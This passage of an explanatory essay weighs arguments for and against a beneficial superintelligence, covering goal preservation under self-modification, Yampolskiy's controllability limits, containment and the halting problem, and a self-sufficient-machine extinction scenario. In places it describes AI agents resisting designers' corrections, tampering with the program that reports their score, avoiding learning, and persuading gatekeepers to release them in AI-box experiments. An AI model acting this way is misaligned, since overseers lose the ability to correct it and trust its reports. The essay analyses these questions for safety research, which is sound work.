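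Suppose the machine expects to win half the time, so that it earns 0.5 per step, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 percent. Playing on is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + …, which comes to 5. A constant score of 1 would be worth 10. If the machine changed its goal it would stop trying, and suppose it then won nothing. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
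|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as before | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change will affect its play | 5 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each type. They show that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only make changes that leave it acting optimally by its original goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The later theorem drops that restriction, so it also covers agents that settle ties arbitrarily.

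These results answer part of the worry about self-improvement, since becoming more capable doesn't by itself make a machine abandon its goal. They assume the machine knows what each modification would do to it. They also don't rule out other kinds of cheating. The chess machine might keep its goal of winning but tamper with the program that reports who won.

As an argument for benefit, the theorem depends almost entirely on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the machine's original utility function captures what we want. They measure performance by that function, and they call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological" because such agents maximise it. If the original function is wrong, the theorem implies that the machine will keep the mistake, and Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

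A machine that learns our values can run into the same difficulty. If learning changes its utility function, it will judge those changes as losses by its present function, and a realistic agent would rather modify itself so that it doesn't learn. Russell's design avoids this because the goal of satisfying people's preferences stays the same while the machine's beliefs about those preferences change, which gives it a reason to keep learning. But if its list of possible preferences leaves out the valley, it will use that faulty list to judge any proposed correction to the list.

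## Arguments that a beneficial superintelligence is impossible

A definition can make a beneficial superintelligence impossible as easily as it can make one possible. If a machine must never harm anyone to count as beneficial, then probably no superintelligence would qualify. Ambulances wouldn't qualify either, because they sometimes hit people. Arguments for impossibility therefore need the same tests as arguments for possibility.

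### Who has to prove what

Roman Yampolskiy writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody has shown that people could control highly capable AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he repeats that he knows of no published proof "or even rigorous argumentation" that the control problem is solvable in principle. He defines this problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He adds that computer scientists normally make sure a problem isn't unsolvable before investing in solving it.

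If he is right about the literature, the possibility claim is unproven, but that doesn't make it false. Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and hardly anyone concludes that it is false. A failed search for a proof is informative only to the extent that the search was thorough, just as failing to see your keys in a glance around the house is weak evidence that they aren't there.

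Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says that a friendly AI is impossible, because that is a claim about every possible design for a mind and a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky noticed that people call something impossible either when they can prove from stated axioms that it can't be done or when they can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he is looking for the first kind of impossibility, so he bears a burden of proof himself.

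Whoever makes a claim has to support it, but someone who says only that we don't know has nothing to prove. Whether to allow anyone to build a superintelligence is a separate question. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe before selling it, but a regulator who refuses a licence isn't claiming that the drug couldn't be safe. Likewise, someone who demands strong evidence from anyone who wants to build a superintelligence need not believe that a beneficial one is impossible.

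### Obeying every order

*On Controllability of AI* distinguishes four kinds of control. Suppose that a patient who is breathing oxygen from a tank tells a nursing machine to bring him a lit cigarette:

- **Explicit control:** the machine does exactly what he says and starts a fire.
- **Implicit control:** it adds some common sense, so it turns off the oxygen first.
- **Aligned control:** it works out what he is trying to achieve, which is to calm his nerves, and brings him a nicotine patch.
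- **Delegated control:** it decides for itself what is best for him in the long run and enrols him in a course to help him quit.

Yampolskiy's main argument is that people can't have both complete control over a superintelligence and complete safety. People will sometimes order something dangerous, so they are safer if the machine can overrule them, but then they are no longer in control.

*On Controllability of AI* also contains a short proof that complete explicit control is impossible. Someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" Obeying this order would mean disobeying it, so whatever the machine does, there is an order that it fails to carry out.

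The proof works, but it would work equally well for a waiter. A waiter who ignores one nonsensical order and carries out all the others is under as much control as any restaurant needs, so nobody concludes that restaurants can't control their waiters. No premise of the proof concerns intelligence, so it can't show that a superintelligence would be especially hard to control.

Yampolskiy's other standard is nearly as strict. He concludes that we can at best hope for safer AI, never 100 percent safe AI, and he thinks that isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out this century without a superintelligence and a 2 percent chance with a particular one. That superintelligence isn't 100 percent safe, but it makes extinction much less likely. Yampolskiy could reply that no superintelligence would lower the risk, but he would need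 a further argument for that.

Most people would be content with less than complete control. A patient might want the final say over his own treatment but be glad that a machine refuses to set fire to the ward. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that a compromise between control and safety could still be very beneficial. Given that concession, the argument from control is compatible with the claim that a beneficial superintelligence is possible.

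Yampolskiy also chooses the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent, because a solution for that case would cover the easier ones. But a proof that the hardest case has no solution doesn't show that the easier ones have none. Yampolskiy gives a program that plays noughts and crosses as an example of an AI that people can fully control, and leaves the cases in between for later work. The possibility claim is true if even one beneficial superintelligence is possible, and that one might be a machine that never redesigns itself.

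### A machine with three perfections

The problem of evil is a much older impossibility argument from the philosophy of religion. J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that the existence of evil is logically inconsistent with an all-powerful and wholly good God. *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (Barta, 2023) adapts this kind of argument to machines.

In traditional theology, God is omnipotent, omniscient and omnibenevolent. A machine is a finite physical thing, so Barta replaces "omni-" with "optimally". A godlike superintelligence is optimally capable, optimally knowledgeable and optimally aligned, which means that it is as powerful, as intelligent and as good as possible. The argument then goes roughly like this:

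1. If a godlike superintelligence exists, it is optimally capable, optimally intelligent and optimally aligned.
2. Unless optimal intelligence and optimal alignment happen to coincide, a physical system that has the first lacks the second.
3. If they do coincide, then at the optimum no gain in intelligence or capability costs any alignment.
4. At the optimum, some gain in intelligence or capability does cost some alignment.
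5. So no godlike superintelligence exists.

The argument is valid, and it depends mostly on the fourth premise. Barta thinks we should accept this premise by default, because one example is enough to establish a trade-off, whereas someone who denies that any exist has to rule out every case. Most engineering problems also involve trade-offs. He adds stories about how intelligence or power might undermine goodness. A machine might have to run an experiment so energetic that it destroys the experimenter, or it might discover that morality is an illusion. Competition might crowd out kindness, or a very powerful machine might decide that morality is only for the weak.

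Barta says nobody can strictly disprove these stories, so we should give each some credence, and only one has to be true. But this makes the fourth premise only somewhat probable, and the conclusion that no such machine exists requires that premise to be true.

Even if the premise is true, the argument rules out only a machine that is perfect in every respect. Suppose that intelligence and alignment each have a maximum score of 100, and that the laws of physics limit the total to 180. A machine could then score 90 on both, though not 100. If the cleverest human scores 10 for intelligence, that machine is a superintelligence by any ordinary standard, and its alignment is close to the maximum. A trade-off would make a beneficial superintelligence impossible only if it were so steep that every machine much cleverer than people did more harm than good.

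Barta compares optimal alignment to perfect purity in materials, which engineers can approach but never reach. The comparison suggests that perfection may not matter. Chipmakers use silicon that is more than 99.9999999 percent pure, which is enough for the chips to work.

Barta's definition makes an aligned superintelligence impossible because it requires the best of everything, whereas Roko's allowed one because it required only the best outcome. We can't learn from either definition whether a machine far cleverer than people could do them good. Barta also wants governments to demand "airtight proof of conceptual possibility" before anyone tries to build a superintelligence. This is the wrong proof to demand because it would show only that the idea is consistent, as is the idea of a mill that runs without fuel. A regulator needs to know whether the particular machine is safe.

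### No program can check every program

Some programs stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input.

Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H doesn't always give the right answer.

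Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no one can always tell whether a program will harm people. They describe a program that first runs another program, T, and then harms people. T has no contact with the outside world, so the whole program harms people if and only if T stops. Anyone who could always predict this could therefore always tell whether T will stop, which Turing showed to be impossible.

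For example, T could search for an even number that refutes Goldbach's conjecture and stop if it finds one. A program that runs T and then releases poison gas is dangerous only if the conjecture is false. A perfect harm detector would therefore have to settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do since 1742.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to much more than whether a program stops. It covers any property of what programs compute, such as printing only even numbers, that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can determine for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

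The theorem rules out a procedure that can determine for every program whether it is harmful, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program is safe. The press release's headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes much further than that. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads the code can see that it is harmless. In the same way, no procedure can settle every mathematical question, yet we can prove Pythagoras's theorem.

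Alfonseca and colleagues also set a demanding standard for the system that does the checking. They call a superintelligence containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Their theorem allows for a more cautious inspector that blocks everything nobody has proved safe, much as airport security officers confiscate a bottle of water without testing it. This inspector would block the Goldbach program even if it is harmless, along with some useful programs, but would never let a harmful one through if the proofs were correct.

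### What if the program is a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify some software, such as programs that schedule trains, but say that verification methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs. A machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors, a general-purpose programming language and the state of the whole world as its input. They assume that it could run any program, including the troublesome ones in the proof.

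CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber can carry out any program too, but people don't usually carry out random ones. Similarly, a superintelligence would mostly run programs that were likely to finish and help it solve a problem.

CSER is right that an ability to run any program doesn't make a machine impossible to predict. A program that only prints one line is easy to predict, even if it is written in a general-purpose language. A superintelligence might still need to write new programs for new problems, but it could limit each one to a billion steps, so it would know that they all stop. That wouldn't tell it whether a drug that one of them recommends is safe, because safety depends on people's bodies as well as on the program. CSER accepts that complex programs can have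 unintended consequences and considers them a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard prediction can be. Among simple computing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. In 1989, two researchers found the five-state record-holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether another five-state machine would beat it. An online group proved in 2024 that none does. If machines with five states are this hard to predict, a superintelligence with vastly more should be harder to check.

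But researchers look for busy beavers because those machines behave so strangely. Software for landing aeroplanes has far more states, but engineers can reason about it because they wrote it with that in mind. Whether people could check a superintelligence depends more on how they build it than on its size. This is not entirely reassuring, because engineers train today's most capable systems instead of writing them line by line, and often can't explain how those systems work.

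The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. If nothing outside affects it, then within about that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Running the machine for long enough would therefore show whether it stops, which is possible in principle but would take too long in practice.

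### Does the theorem imply that some superintelligences are harmless?

The theorem is hard to reconcile with the claim that every superintelligence is harmful. If they were all harmful, a checker that always output "harmful" would classify every one correctly. So if no checker can separate the harmful superintelligences from the harmless ones, there must be some of each.

This doesn't prove that any superintelligence is beneficial. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the harmless machine is harmless because it is inert, stuck running T forever. Their definition of a superintelligent machine is also very weak. It requires a programmable machine that receives information from the world, acts on the world and can simulate any other program, so a laptop with a printer would qualify if its memory were unlimited.

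A parallel argument would therefore show that nobody can contain laptops. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that people could be equally confident about a superintelligence. In the best case, they write, a checker would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is unacceptable to someone who wants a perfect guarantee, but most people accept small risks, such as the risk of taking a train.

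### Properties that depend on speed

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we might not know when a superintelligence has arrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) objects that the theorem covers only what a program computes, whereas intelligence may also depend on how fast it runs.

Every program has infinitely many slower versions that give the same answers, because a programmer can always add pointless steps. Suppose a superintelligence must beat people at bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. A program that chose the same moves as a superintelligence but took a million years would fail. Two programs can therefore compute the same thing even if only one is a superintelligence, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

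Fox thinks the same is true of morality. One decision that comes too late wouldn't make a driverless school bus immoral, any more than it would a human driver. But a machine that deliberates for too long in almost every morally important situation isn't moral. He offers these time limits as conjectures, and claims only that Rice's theorem leaves open whether anyone can determine which machines are intelligent or moral. He agrees with Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can check containment for every machine if containment depends purely on a machine's outputs.

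Fox suspects that containment is undecidable even if it also depends on how a machine works. His evidence includes five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried, by text chat, to persuade someone playing its gatekeeper to let him out. Yudkowsky succeeded in three. These results are a good reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they are not evidence about what a procedure can decide about programs.

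Nayebi's result about agents that break the rules likewise excludes only a test that works for every agent. Some people appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that hard-coded commands could never contain an AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some questions about numbers unanswered. A machine's rules might also leave some cases open, as a hospital's rules do, but that doesn't mean the machine will do harm in those cases.

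People who want a beneficial superintelligence only need to be able to judge one machine, rather than every possible machine, and they can choose its design. The computability results do show that they can't build the machine first and then rely on a universal test to determine whether it is safe. Fox worries that if machines become too hard to understand, they might as well have arrived from outer space.

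### Machines that make their own spare parts

Another argument for impossibility relies on physics and natural selection, and it doesn't demand perfect obedience or perfect goodness. Its defenders think that even a machine with good goals would end up killing everyone, because of what its parts would do over time:

1. A fully self-sufficient machine has to make its own spare parts and learn new programs without help from people.
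2. To remain safe, it has to detect how its parts affect the world, predict what will follow and correct whatever would harm people.
3. It can detect and correct only a small share of these effects.
4. New parts and programs vary slightly. If some variant has effects that lead to more copies of itself, it becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted that.
5. Hardware needs different conditions from people. For example, chipmakers melt silicon at over 1,400 degrees Celsius, and finished chips run best when they are very cold.
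6. So the machine gradually changes the planet to suit its hardware, and people die out.

This argument is about competition among the parts of one machine, not between machines as in the earlier argument from natural selection, so it would apply even to a benevolent superintelligence with no rivals. If it is right, it supports mishka's conjecture that only a world without a superintelligence can be safe. Checking the parts could make the problem worse, because a check removes the harmful variants it detects and leaves the others to spread, just as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria.

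Critics reply that an aligned and sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this. Since it wouldn't want people to die, it would prevent the change, if necessary by shutting down itself and every other AI. The argument's defenders answer that this assumes the machine can control effects that are beyond its control by the third step.

The defenders are right that foreseeing a harm doesn't guarantee being able to prevent it. A doctor may foresee an epidemic and be unable to stop it. Critics beg the question if they simply assume that an aligned machine would succeed. But shutting down takes much less knowledge than controlling every effect. Someone who notices that a bath is about to overflow can turn off the tap without predicting where each drop would go. The machine would have to notice the trend early enough and still be able to stop its factories. If it stopped them, it would no longer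 be a superintelligence, but it could have done a great deal of good before then.

The third step also needs more support than its defenders give it. Incomplete control can be good enough, even if they are right that control is always incomplete. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. Our bodies face a problem similar to the one in the argument, because cancer cells multiply at the body's expense and natural selection among cells favours them. Yet most people's bodies keep cancer in check for decades. Having more parts needn't make this harder, since elephants have far more cells than people do and die of cancer less often.

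A machine could also make copying errors very rare. Suppose that each stored copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If the machine keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. The argument's defenders reply that protecting stored bits doesn't help a machine predict whether a newly learned program will have harmful effects in the outside world. That is true, so the argument depends on how well such a machine could test new programs before using them, which nobody knows.

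Like Yampolskiy's argument, this one depends on demanding definitions. It defines general AI as machinery that maintains itself without human help. But a superintelligence in Good's or Bostrom's sense could rely on human engineers to replace its parts and decide which new programs to install. Competition might push companies to do without the engineers, but that is a prediction about companies, not part of the definition of superintelligence.

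"Safe" can also be too strict a standard if it means safe forever. Suppose a machine has a one in a million chance of causing extinction each year. People would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years with it, and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten million. No human society could guarantee its own survival for that long either.

The argument's defenders say that in practice they mean decades to centuries, and one estimate is that the machines would destroy life as we know it in less than 500 years. That timescale makes theirs the most serious argument for impossibility, because almost everyone wants a machine that will still be safe for their great-grandchildren. If they are right about self-sufficient machines, nobody should build one. But such a machine might halve child deaths in its first fifty years, so whether it could count as beneficial depends on how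 long the benefit has to last.
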